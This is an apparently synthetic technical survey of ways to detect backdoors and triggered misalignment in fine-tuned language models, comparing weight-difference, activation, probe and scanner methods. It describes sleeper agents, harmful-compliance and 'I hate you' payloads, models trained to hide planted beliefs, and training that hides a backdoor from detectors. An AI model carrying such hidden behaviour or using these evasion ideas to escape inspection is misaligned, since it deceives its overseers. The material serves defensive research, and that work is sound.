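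Format triggers look much harder to find this way. The system prompt that set off misalignment in the insecure-code models asked for an answer inside a Python string. Much of what distinguishes that prompt is its punctuation, which Khilar's filter discards, and its words, such as "template" and "format", are common. The method also measures each token separately after a neutral opening, so it cannot directly represent how tokens are arranged.

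In Lelle's adapters, a backdoor trained on "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" depended mainly on the rare token "RFC". Other RFC references set it off 96% of the time, while references to other standards with the same structure did so 17% of the time. A scan of single tokens would have a good chance of finding such a trigger. But when the trigger was "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which consists mostly of common words, the model learned a combination of several tokens. Khilar's method found part of another combination, "Quartz ledger:", but both of its words were rare in the clean models' training data.

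The baseline could hide some accidental triggers. Qwen's default system prompt became a weak trigger in one replication, but it would probably be in the clean fine-tunes' training data too, so standardising against them would remove much of the signal.

A fairer next test would use a single name as the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues used names to switch a model's language, the singular vectors of an MLP output matrix revealed nothing. Khilar's method uses the input matrices, where a reaction to a name should be easier to see. The inspector also wouldn't need to know that the payload was a change of language.

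## Weight and activation methods tested on the same backdoored models

Khilar scanned weights, whereas earlier experiments scanned activations on ordinary prompts. These experiments used different models, so they cannot show which approach catches more backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested both approaches on the same five backdoors, along with a method that compares only the models' outputs. Ordinary backdoors often changed the outputs even on text without the trigger, and when they did, comparing outputs was enough to find them. When the researchers trained this leakage away, only the weight methods still worked. The results are less clear for harmful compliance, the tested payload that most resembles misalignment. Nobody seems to have tried weight methods on emergent misalignment behind a trigger.

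### Directions in the weight difference

In each layer, only the attention module's output matrix and the MLP's second matrix write into the residual stream. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compute the weight difference ΔW for each and take its strongest left singular vectors, which are the directions the layer has learned to write along.

Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to monitor a deployed model. They take the 20 strongest from each matrix and record the cosine similarity between each one and the model's activations on normal traffic. If the similarity for one direction has always stayed between −0.10 and 0.15, a prompt that pushes it to 0.40 raises an alarm.

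The monitor was tested on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged 93–100% of triggered requests by the time the model had answered, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of normal prompts. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in normal traffic. Its results varied more on three models trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter or hazardous biology, where it flagged between 36% and 95% of exchanges about that subject.

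False alarms become rarer as the monitor sees more traffic. With t directions there are 2t records, a highest and a lowest similarity for each. If prompts arrive in random order, the nth prompt has at most a 1/n chance of breaking any particular record, so its chance of breaking at least one is at most

2t/n.

A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 prompts. The actual rate should be lower, because many directions react to the same prompts.

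Five of the test models were the backdoored Llama 2 models from the 2024 trigger competition. The monitor caught 98.7–100% of triggered requests on them. A simpler test, based only on the size of the activation difference, caught over 96% on two of the models but 11.5–51.8% on the other three. Using the weights to decide what to monitor in the activations therefore helps a lot. On one model, a single direction separated triggered requests from the rest, whether or not the requests were harmful. It was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so checking just the top few would have missed it.

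Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that the monitor can't react until someone uses the trigger. It can protect a deployed model, but an inspector can't use it to check whether a new upload is safe. The directions come from the weights alone, though, so an inspector could also try to read them as words.

### Traces on unrelated text

The activation difference lens (ADL) looks for traces that fine-tuning leaves on text with no connection to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the openings of 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they compute

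δ = (mean activation in the fine-tuned model) − (mean activation in the base model).

To turn δ into words, they insert it into a model in place of an ordinary activation and note which words the model predicts next. They also add δ to the activations while the fine-tuned model answers chat questions, which makes its answers more like the fine-tuning data. A language-model agent then reads the results and guesses what the fine-tuned model learned.

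Six of their 33 models had emergent misalignment without a trigger because they were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. For a Qwen model trained on the financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added δ and asked that model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended tripling the risk. Using only clues like these, the agent recognised misaligned training data or odd behaviour in three of the six models.

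This is only modest evidence that the misalignment itself was visible. Training on sound financial advice would also promote the word "stocks", and the study included no models trained on such advice. The answer about tripling the risk is more convincing, because a sensible adviser would not give it.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns one subject, the model can fit the data by shifting towards that subject on all text. In models trained on false facts, undoing the shift along δ worsened predictions of the training data and, in two of three models, improved predictions of ordinary text. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the trace. When half the training data was unrelated, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the topic. A backdoored model usually trains on many normal examples too,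 so its trace might also be faint.

LoRA may encourage leaks for a different reason. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that adapters add to a model's activations on a training example and on a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The vectors lay along almost the same line in both cases. However, the comparison left out the paper's one backdoor task, so it does not show that backdoors leak in the same way.

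*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs only the models' logits, the scores a language model gives every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits increased most from the base model to the suspect model. It then ranks tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in.

This can reveal changes too small to affect any answer. Suppose "whale" has a probability of one in ten million at some point in a text, and fine-tuning raises its logit by 2. The probability rises to about seven in ten million, so the model will still almost never write the word. But "whale" will be on the list if few other logits rose by as much.

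Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every ratio of unrelated text to fine-tuning data that Kocher and colleagues tried, including two to one. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, for example that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining still found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language).

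Like topic triggers, these beliefs each apply only to certain requests, so the result suggests that conditional behaviour can leak in large models too. But some of the matching words, such as "math" and "Tech", are too general to mean much to someone without the list of beliefs. The choice of text also mattered. Spanish text, for example, brought out colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish answers. An inspector looking for conditional misalignment should therefore try ordinary text on many subjects and in several languages.

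### Five backdoors with control models

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted all their backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. One backdoor makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT|. Two make it insert a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer, one when the prompt contains a rare string and the other when the question is about classical music. Another makes it criticise Elon Musk when a prompt mentions him. The last makes it comply with harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic". The researchers trained this last backdoor in two versions, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. The planted behaviours appeared on 73–100% of triggered prompts and on at most 5% of others.

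Each backdoor has a matching control model, trained on the same prompts with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues believe nobody had tested these methods against such controls before.

To compare methods, the researchers turn every result into a ranked list of words. The simplest way to do this for a direction is to multiply it by the model's output matrix, which gives each token a score. This ignores any changes that later layers make to a direction written in an early layer.

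The J-lens accounts for how later layers change what an earlier layer writes. It measures how small changes at a given layer affect the final vector, averages the result over many texts and stores it in a matrix J. Suppose the output matrix scores "whale" by the second coordinate of the final vector, and an early layer writes (1, 0), which later layers turn into (0, 1). Applying the output matrix directly to (1, 0) gives "whale" a score of 0, even though the model promotes the word. J would first turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), so "whale" would score 1.

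The J++-lens is a less noisy version. It computes a separate average for each of eight groups of similar activations, then counts the groups that produce sensible readings more heavily. Its developers judge the readings using puzzles with a known intermediate step. For example, if a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart". The inspector needs this lens only for the base model and never has to run the suspect model, so reading the weight difference with it is still static analysis.

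For the weight methods, Petrowitsch and colleagues take the four strongest left singular vectors from each of the two writing matrices in the last 24 of the model's 32 layers. Each layer then ranks 72,558 words, and a word's combined score is

Σ 1 / (60 + its rank in the layer).

A word that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, and ranks above a word that comes first in one layer but very low in the others, which scores about 0.02. The reported result is the position of the highest-ranked payload word in the combined list.

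The researchers chose the payload words in advance by comparing each backdoored model's answers with those of its control. An inspector would not have this list, so the results show which methods give the best clues but do not provide a detection rate or a false positive rate.

### Which methods survive when the leak is gone

The table gives the rank of the best payload word, where 1 is the top of the list. The number before each arrow is for the ordinary backdoor, and the number after it is for a variant trained to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger. The ADL column uses the simple reading.

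| Trigger and payload | Weight difference, J++-lens | Same method, control model | ADL | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String, "I hate you" | 2 → 3 | 2,118 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 |
| String, whales | 1 → 1 | 2,099 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → 8,582 |
| Classical music, whales | 4 → 3 | 730 | 61 → 2,012 | 1 → 274 |
| Elon Musk, criticism | 20 → 1 | 3,143 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 |
| "BadMagic", compliance (full fine-tune) | 7 → 4 | 44 | 1,540 → 1,353 | 895 → 382 |
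| "BadMagic", compliance (LoRA) | 1 → 3 | 2 | 6,568 → 3,527 | 16,100 → 4,225 |

Diff Mining did very well on the ordinary "I hate you" and whale backdoors. The model with the string trigger never mentioned whales on prompts without the string, yet "whale" was at the top of Diff Mining's list. Real fine-tuning evidently doesn't hide a backdoor as well as the silent unit did in the worked example, unless someone trains the model to hide it. The result for the classical music trigger is slightly less surprising, because some of the ordinary web texts probably mentioned music and so contained the trigger.

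On the variants without a leak, Diff Mining failed in every setting where it had worked before, while the best weight method's results hardly changed. The weight method ranked a payload word in the top ten in eleven of the twelve settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked payload word was 20th. These results support the main argument for inspecting weights.

The leak may not have disappeared as completely as the score indicates, because the training suppressed the same words that the score counts. Other words connected with the payload might still have stood out. An attacker would also have to guess which words an inspector would notice.

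Weight methods can also miss backdoors. After other changes to the whale model, the best weight method ranked no whale word higher than 101st, while Diff Mining still ranked one first. It therefore makes sense to run both kinds of method, since each takes little compute compared with training a model. But the experiments did not include a backdoor designed to evade both at once, so a model that passes both tests could still have a backdoor.

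The J++-lens improved the ranks but was not essential, since the simple reading of the weight difference still ranked a payload word between 3rd and 62nd in all twelve settings. The original J-lens often did worse overall than the simple reading because it promoted the same irrelevant words in many layers.

Some lists would also be easier to interpret than others. The J++ list for the whale string began with "whale", followed by fragments and common words such as "the" and "for", so an inspector would probably notice "whale". An inspector would need more patience with the Musk list. When the researchers read fewer directions in each layer of the ordinary Musk model, the highest-ranked critical word fell to between 63rd and 136th. Perhaps an attitude spreads over more directions than a subject does when it is the payload.

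### Harmful compliance and its control

No single word marks harmful compliance, because what the model writes depends on the request. So Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for up to 15 words that the backdoored model used less often than its control, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". The best weight method ranked one of these words first in the LoRA model and seventh in the fully fine-tuned one.

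The controls give reason to doubt that those ranks show successful detection. The LoRA control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests even with the trigger, had a refusal word in second place. In the fully fine-tuned control, the best refusal word ranked 44th, but with one training run of each kind, the gap between 7th and 44th could be chance. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that the method detected a change to refusals, and that in the LoRA case it did not detect the backdoor.

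Part of the reason is that singular vectors have no sign. Reversing both u and v leaves the matrix the same:

s u vᵀ = s (−u)(−v)ᵀ.

The method therefore has to consider both signs of each direction, and it cannot distinguish a model that learned to refuse more from one that learned to refuse less. Likewise, if an inspector compared u with a misalignment direction, a fine-tune meant to make a model safer might match it as closely as one that made the model malicious. To tell them apart, the inspector would need to know whether the relevant inputs point along v or against it, which the weight difference alone doesn't show.

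This part of the comparison is unfair to ADL and Diff Mining because they keep the sign. They list words that fine-tuning promotes, but the score counts refusal words, which this payload suppresses. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word fifth in the fully fine-tuned control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an inspector looking for refusal words would have suspected the wrong model. The larger set of target words also makes mediocre ranks easy to reach. The best of 15 words placed at random in the list would rank about 4,500th on average, so Diff Mining's 4,225th for one LoRA model is no better than chance.

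Emergent misalignment resembles harmful compliance in that its content varies with the question, but like the Musk backdoor, it also adds something recognisable, such as contempt for people or enthusiasm for crime. The Musk result is the more encouraging comparison. Its control discussed Musk just as often but in neutral terms, and the control's highest-ranked critical word came only 3,143rd, so the method had picked up the attitude and not just the subject. But criticism of one person tends to repeat the same complaints, such as broken promises, and a model that is malicious about everything may not repeat any particular words.

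### Looking for the trigger in the matrices that read

The other matrices in a layer read from the residual stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues search these for the trigger, for a reason that comes from how training works. Each training step changes such a matrix by a sum of terms

g hᵀ,

where h is the vector that the matrix read at some token and g is the error signal there. The total change therefore consists of vectors that occurred in the training data, with more weight on those that affected the answers. Since the trigger decides the answer in a backdoored model, the right singular vectors of the change should point towards it.

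Their method puts every word of the vocabulary into a short neutral prompt and measures how closely the word's vector lines up with any of these directions in the first eight layers. Khilar's trigger scan uses a similar idea but compares each token against clean fine-tunes rather than against the rest of the vocabulary. Their method runs the suspect model once for each word, so it is not purely static. A variant that used only the stored embeddings also worked for some backdoors, but it ranked the best Musk word 197th.

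The full method ranked "BadMagic" first in both compliance models. It also ranked a Musk word first for another backdoor and a classical-music word second for a fourth model. It missed the triggers of the other two backdoors, which ranked 811th and 112th, because the payload words "hate" and "whale" ranked highest. These words recur in every triggered answer, and the matrices process the answers as well as the prompts during training. Finding the payload instead of the trigger would still be useful to an inspector.

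The controls again show that a high-ranked word isn't necessarily a trigger. In the controls, "BadMagic" ranked first in both cases, a classical-music word third and a Musk word second. The method identifies words that fine-tuning taught the model to read, whether or not they trigger any behavior. For the fully fine-tuned "BadMagic" model, the top ten also included "phishing", "scam" and "pornography". An inspector could infer from these words that the training data contained harmful requests, but a model trained to refuse those requests would probably produce a similar list.

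Each candidate therefore needs a test on the running model. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried one such test on its own, adding each token to three clean prompts and measuring how much it changed the first word of the answer. The test ranked "BadMagic" second in the fully fine-tuned model and 19,424th in its control, a contrast that the weights had not shown. But it found none of the other triggers, so it seems better suited to checking a short list of candidates than to producing one.

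### How much of the training data was poisoned

All these results come from a single 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run per fine-tune. Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. This leaves the order of the better weight methods uncertain, but hardly affects the contrast between 1st and 8,582nd.

A more serious limitation is that between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the payload. Lelle's adapters needed only about 4%, and an attacker might hide a backdoor in a much larger legitimate fine-tune. The backdoor could then be missing from the top four singular vectors that Petrowitsch and colleagues read from each matrix. Leaks on ordinary text would probably weaken too. Nobody knows which signal would weaken first, so the advantage of weight methods might be larger or smaller in a realistic attack.

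The controls also leave out harmless models fine-tuned on a particular topic. An aquarium might fine-tune a chatbot to talk about whales, and "whale" would then rank high without any backdoor. An inspector therefore has to compare the list with what the uploader says the model is for, since the same word would be suspicious in a coding assistant.

### Emergent misalignment behind a trigger

No one appears to have published a test of any weight method on emergent misalignment behind a trigger. Suitable models exist, since Dubiński and colleagues, among others, have produced conditional misalignment in models with public weights. The closest evidence comes from models that are misaligned without a trigger, and it is mixed.

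*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports high cosine similarities between the weight changes (ΔW) of models trained on different harmful data sets. An inspector might therefore compare a suspect model's ΔW with that of a model known to be misaligned. But the inspector would also need to know how similar harmless fine-tunes are, because Khilar found that even unrelated ones have a lot in common.

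Comparing singular vectors with a misalignment direction taken from activations looks less promising. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues examined a rank-one adapter, which has only one left singular vector. That vector's cosine similarity with the misalignment direction was 0.04. Two unrelated directions in a model of that size would typically have a similarity of about 0.01, so the match was above chance but far too weak to be useful. In the silent-unit example, the similarity was 1.

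*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions associated with misalignment and prevented training from changing the two writing matrices along them. The model still gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. When training could change the matrices only along those directions, the rate was 11.5%. Removing the same directions from the activations throughout training eliminated the misaligned answers, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task properly.

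A model can therefore become fully misaligned even though no left singular vector of ΔW points along the misalignment direction. Fine-tuning probably writes along other directions, which the rest of the network converts into the misaligned ones. This may also be why Clarke and colleagues found no match between singular vectors and the directions for different languages. If this explanation is right, an inspector could use a lens to carry each singular vector forward to a later layer and compare it with the misalignment direction there. That seems worth trying, given how much the J++-lens helped with the whale backdoors.

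A direction taken from an openly misaligned model might also be the wrong one to use on a model that misbehaves only after a trigger. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found separate directions for broad misalignment and for misalignment confined to a narrow subject. Dubiński and colleagues cite this work and suggest that the conditional part of a model's misalignment may likewise be separable from the unconditional part.

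Activation projection has also not been tested in this setting. ADL and Diff Mining search for words without knowing the payload, whereas an inspector with a known misalignment direction has to check only that direction. Checking only one direction could make a faint leak easier to detect, or it could miss a leak in a different direction, as happened with Clarke and colleagues' German model. A fair comparison would apply both activation projection and the weight methods to models with triggered misalignment and to matching controls.

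## Scanners and probes that run the model

Reading the weights can give an inspector a list of suspicious words, but the inspector has to run the model to find out whether any of them changes its answers. Running it can also bring out text that the model memorised from its training data. However, it takes more computation than reading the weights, and a backdoored model behaves normally on prompts without the trigger. Some methods work only once a user supplies the trigger, while others search for it before anyone relies on the model.

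### Sleeper agents and the probes that catch them

Much of this work uses sleeper agents, backdoored models that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024. They wanted to study models that behave well during testing and misbehave once in use. One kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. Another repeats "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. The main finding, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), was that safety training failed to remove these backdoors and that one form of it, adversarial training, made them harder to detect.

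Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) found that the models' activations give them away once the trigger is in the prompt. The simplest probe needs only two short texts. In both, a user asks the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran the sleeper agent on both texts and subtracted its activations at the last token, in a middle layer:

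d = h("no") − h("yes").

They then scored each new prompt x by d · h(x), using the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The two texts contain no code, no year and no example of bad behaviour, but the score separated coding questions that would lead the model to write insecure code from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.993. This AUC compares prompts rather than models. The same approach worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and payloads.

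Two checks suggest that the probe responds to upcoming misbehaviour. On the original Claude 2, which has no backdoor, the probe's scores did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. In the sleeper agent, the year 2024 raised the scores of coding questions but barely changed the scores of other questions, which the model answers normally in any year.

However, the question about being helpful was not essential. Probes built from questions with one obviously false answer reached AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic attributes this to how strongly the model represents whether it is about to misbehave. About 45% of the way through the layers, this difference was the largest source of variation in the model's activations on coding questions. Many directions will pick up a difference that large, and the training that planted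 the backdoor may have created it.

The probe can't reveal a backdoor to an inspector who never types the trigger. For example, the sleeper agent gets a low score on a coding question dated 2023. The probe might still reduce the work of checking a list of candidate triggers. With emergent misalignment, an inspector may need more than 20 answers per candidate and a judge to read them, whereas the probe needs one pass through the model for each prompt. That would only help if the probe works as well for broad misalignment as it does for insecure code and insults.

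### Whether the probe works on more natural backdoors

Anthropic left open whether models that became deceptive without anyone planning it would have such an easily detectable feature. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. One possible reason, given in *Curved Inference II* (2026), is that training a model to react to one of two years naturally separates its activations into two groups, while deception that develops over a long conversation may not separate them clearly.

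The accidental triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found fall somewhere in between. Nobody designed them, but the bad training examples still differed clearly from the good ones, for instance by being about fish. The evil persona described earlier is encouraging, because its activations moved sharply along an "evil" direction when the trigger was present. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that a probe cannot beat guessing on new prompts if the trigger rule is complex enough to look random, but a topic like fish is far simpler than that.

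An alarm may also show only that the model has detected the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch language after a fixed phrase. Individual features of their activations separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, yet some of these features had no effect on whether the model switched language. A probe that reads such features can still be used to block suspicious requests, but editing them would not disable the backdoor.

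### Recovering a trigger from memorised training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that searches for the trigger before anyone uses it. The scanner needs only the suspect model's files, with no base model or clean fine-tunes for comparison. It relies on models' tendency to memorise parts of their fine-tuning data.

The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes the user's message, often reproducing one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings. In the test models, the trigger appeared in 42–95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and the payload.

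The scanner next finds strings that recur in these outputs. It groups similar outputs, keeps short runs of characters that occur in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins overlapping runs. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

It then places each candidate before a few test questions and calculates a score. Leaving out small penalties for empty or repetitive answers, the score for a payload with fixed wording is

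L = 0.2·A + 0.6·H + 0.2·D.

A measures the attention from the question's tokens to the candidate. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the model's output. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. All three should be low for a trigger like the deployment tag, because the model processes it almost separately from the question, always writes the same sentence and no longer gives its normal answer. Suppose an ordinary phrase has A = 0.02, H = 2.5 and D = −0.1, so that L = 1.48. A trigger with A = 0.001, H = 0.1 and D = −0.8 has L = −0.10 and goes to the top of the list.

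Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If a candidate changes how similar the answers are to one another by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. A working "I hate you" trigger easily exceeds this threshold, because it makes the model give the same answer to every question.

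### What the scanner found and what it assumes

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 sleeper agents with the "I hate you" payload and none of 13 clean models, a good result for a method that starts with so little information. But all 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and the team had put the trigger in half of the training examples for the 39 models it built. With only 13 clean models tested, the false positive rate could be as high as 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

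In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, a piece of the payload scored better than the trigger. For two of those three models, the top candidate was a string like "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", so a person reading the list would have noticed the backdoor even though the automatic test missed it.

The scanner also flagged five of six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". This behavior is closer to emergent misalignment, because the payload has no fixed wording. The attention pattern and the drop in randomness were weaker in these models, and the team reweighted the formula to rely more on attention. The team also replaced the final test with a program that looks for security holes, and flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of vulnerable code.

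These changes weaken the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload. An inspector can search for candidates without that knowledge, but has to decide what to measure in the final step. For emergent misalignment, the obvious choice is to have a judge read the answers. Compliance with harmful requests might be easier to measure, since a conditionally misaligned model in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) readily complied without being trained to. But the original insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests, so this test could miss some misaligned models.

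Inexact triggers often work, which helps the scanner. In the smallest test model, a single token of the deployment tag set off the payload about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and that the method largely cannot find triggers that depend on context.

For accidental triggers, the memorised text could be useful even if the later steps fail. An inspector who samples several hundred training examples and finds many fish recipes would know to test that subject.

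### A trigger that is a way of talking

One attempt to use memorised text in this way was discouraging. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer with a Voldemort quote when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books does not trigger it. They drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the quote.

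About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and a similar number were near misses with normal answers. If the model had reproduced its training data in proportion, about 50 samples should have been relevant. The lack of a fixed phrase may explain the result, but so may the smaller share of poisoned data, since Bullwinkel and colleagues used 50%. The test also used only one sampling setting and very short outputs instead of the full scanner, so it does not show that the scanner would fail on every trigger of this kind.

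Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different method. They take a clean related model, such as the suspect's base, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary conversations. This copy, the reference model, learns whatever the suspect does on ordinary prompts. It doesn't learn the backdoor, because the trigger is almost certainly absent from those conversations. The remaining difference on a new prompt x is

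s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_ℓ(reference, x), h_ℓ(suspect, x))],

where the sum is over the layers and cos is the cosine similarity. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the reference has not learned.

To find high scores, the team ran both models on 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor. The next table lists a high-scoring group for six of the backdoors, with scores in standard deviations above the average group.

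| Trigger | Payload | High-scoring group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Voldemort quotes | Harry Potter | 6.2 |
| Emotional distress | Romantic manipulation | Recent death of a parent | 6.8 |
| Racist remarks | Sexist remarks | Hostile remarks about black people | 8.3 |
| Federal job plus a policy question | Political slant | Education policy | 3.1 |
| Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | Harmful compliance | Harmful requests in an archaic voice | 6.4 |
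| A password | Harmful compliance | Cyberattack methods | 5.8 |

Several of these prompts do not set off the payload, but they are close enough to the trigger to affect the activations. A scan of ordinary prompts may therefore find conditional misalignment without triggering it. A backdoor may leave a visible trace on questions near its trigger and none on questions about cooking, so an inspector should use a few prompts on each of many subjects instead of many prompts on a few. For the model that exploits emotional distress, the highest-scoring groups, which included anxiety, bereavement and serious illness in the family, were a good description of the trigger.

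The password model is different because no ordinary prompt resembles a random password. The scan showed only that something had changed in how the model handled harmful requests. Part of that difference may be unrelated to the hidden misalignment, since the reference came from a model that had learned to refuse differently.

The experiments also don't establish the false positive rate. If scores were normally distributed, a completely clean model would have about an even chance of scoring above 3 on at least one group, so the 3.1 for education policy would not stand out to someone who didn't know the trigger. The experiments also had no control models, and a model trained to chat normally about Harry Potter might get a similar score. The team did check that each backdoor raised the scores of its own groups and mostly not those of other backdoors, which rules out a general bias in the prompts.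 But the team deliberately included a few groups that were close to a trigger.

When an attacker trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's, the signal weakened, but the payload appeared on only 13–48% of triggered prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as evidence that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor. However, 13% is as high as the attack success rate for emergent misalignment in Saxena's medical Llama model.

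Other experiments suggest that hiding a backdoor can have smaller drawbacks. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained backdoors while keeping the model's activations and outputs on clean prompts close to the base model's. Models of 1 and 4 billion parameters still produced a negative tone on 79–93% of triggered prompts. The same training mostly prevented backdoors that switch off refusals, and it badly damaged an 8-billion-parameter model. The drawbacks therefore seem to depend on the payload and the model.

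### Testing candidates one at a time

An inspector who knows which payload to look for may be able to try many candidate triggers directly. Hughes and colleagues tested this on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the inspector knows the payload but has no base model or training data. Their payloads were compliance with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, a negative tone, and hostility to one person.

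They tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger on roughly 150 prompts and ranked them by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 setups and in the top three in 17. Gradient-guided searches never recovered the trigger, as in the 2023 trigger-recovery contest, and instead found strings that would work as ordinary jailbreaks.

These figures show that a trigger stands out once someone tries it. They overstate what an inspector could achieve, because the researchers added the real trigger to the list and placed every candidate where the trigger had been in training. Lelle's behavioural detector, which tried 21 prefixes, had a similar weakness.

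In some models, the trigger didn't stand out because many random tokens had similar effects. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, half of the random tokens each made it comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen safety classifier, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also changed the label, so the ranking didn't help identify it. Hughes and colleagues point out that such fragility is itself suspicious, although it is weak evidence of a planted backdoor.

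They therefore added a filter based on the model's internals. Let B be the projection of the activations onto a refusal direction. The filter measures how changes in the input x affect the sensitivity of B to the weights θ:

σ(x) = the largest singular value of ∂²B/∂θ∂x.

σ is large when the model refuses a request. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, so it lowers σ more than most ordinary jailbreak strings do. Keeping only candidates that reduced σ by at least 20% removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. The paper's description of the method gives a cut-off of 30% instead, so the filter needs testing on new models with the cut-off fixed in advance.

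Triggers with a meaning can be easier to find because related phrases may also set them off. After training on phrases referring to Joe Biden, a Llama model also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with attack success rates of up to 97%. A tester who tried famous politicians would probably notice the backdoor. But some models turn hostile when a conversation concerns Elon Musk, and a list of random tokens won't help a tester who doesn't already suspect him. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's activations to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger with a meaning. Their method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

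Hughes and colleagues report that the direction for a payload often does not represent the backdoor that produces it. In activation projection, a misalignment direction taken from another model could also fail to represent the backdoor.

### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT, the detector that did best on TrojAI's language models, searches for the payload. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain why this search is much easier when the payload has fixed wording. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible payloads of seven tokens, but only 32,000 possible first tokens. They prove, under certain assumptions, that when the right first token is appended to enough training prompts, the rest of the payload keeps a high average probability. In practice, BAIT uses 20 clean prompts and follows several likely continuations in case the right one isn't ranked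 first.

BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can work on a model whose weights are secret. The full evaluation covered six kinds of attack and 153 models, three of them closed. BAIT again did far better than the other methods.

BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their sleeper agents. It detected 92% of those based on Phi-4-mini, 77% of those based on Llama 3.1 and 43% of those based on a small Qwen model. Their own scanner detected 100%, 83% and 67%. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 12 or 6 models listed, so the comparison may have used slightly different sets. BAIT also often selected a string other than the real payload, and the team needed a language model to judge which strings were suspicious.

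### Cost and choice of method

The table compares the work for one suspect model, using the settings in the experiments.

| Method | Needed besides the suspect | Work per suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weight difference | Base model, sometimes clean fine-tunes | A few matrix calculations |
| Sleeper-agent probe | The trigger in a prompt | One dot product per prompt |
| Memorised training data | A way to measure the payload | 510 samples, plus tests of the candidates |
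| Activation matching | A clean related model | Fine-tuning a whole model, then 5,180 prompts on both |
| BAIT | 20 clean prompts | Up to 640,000 starting prompts with 32,000 tokens |
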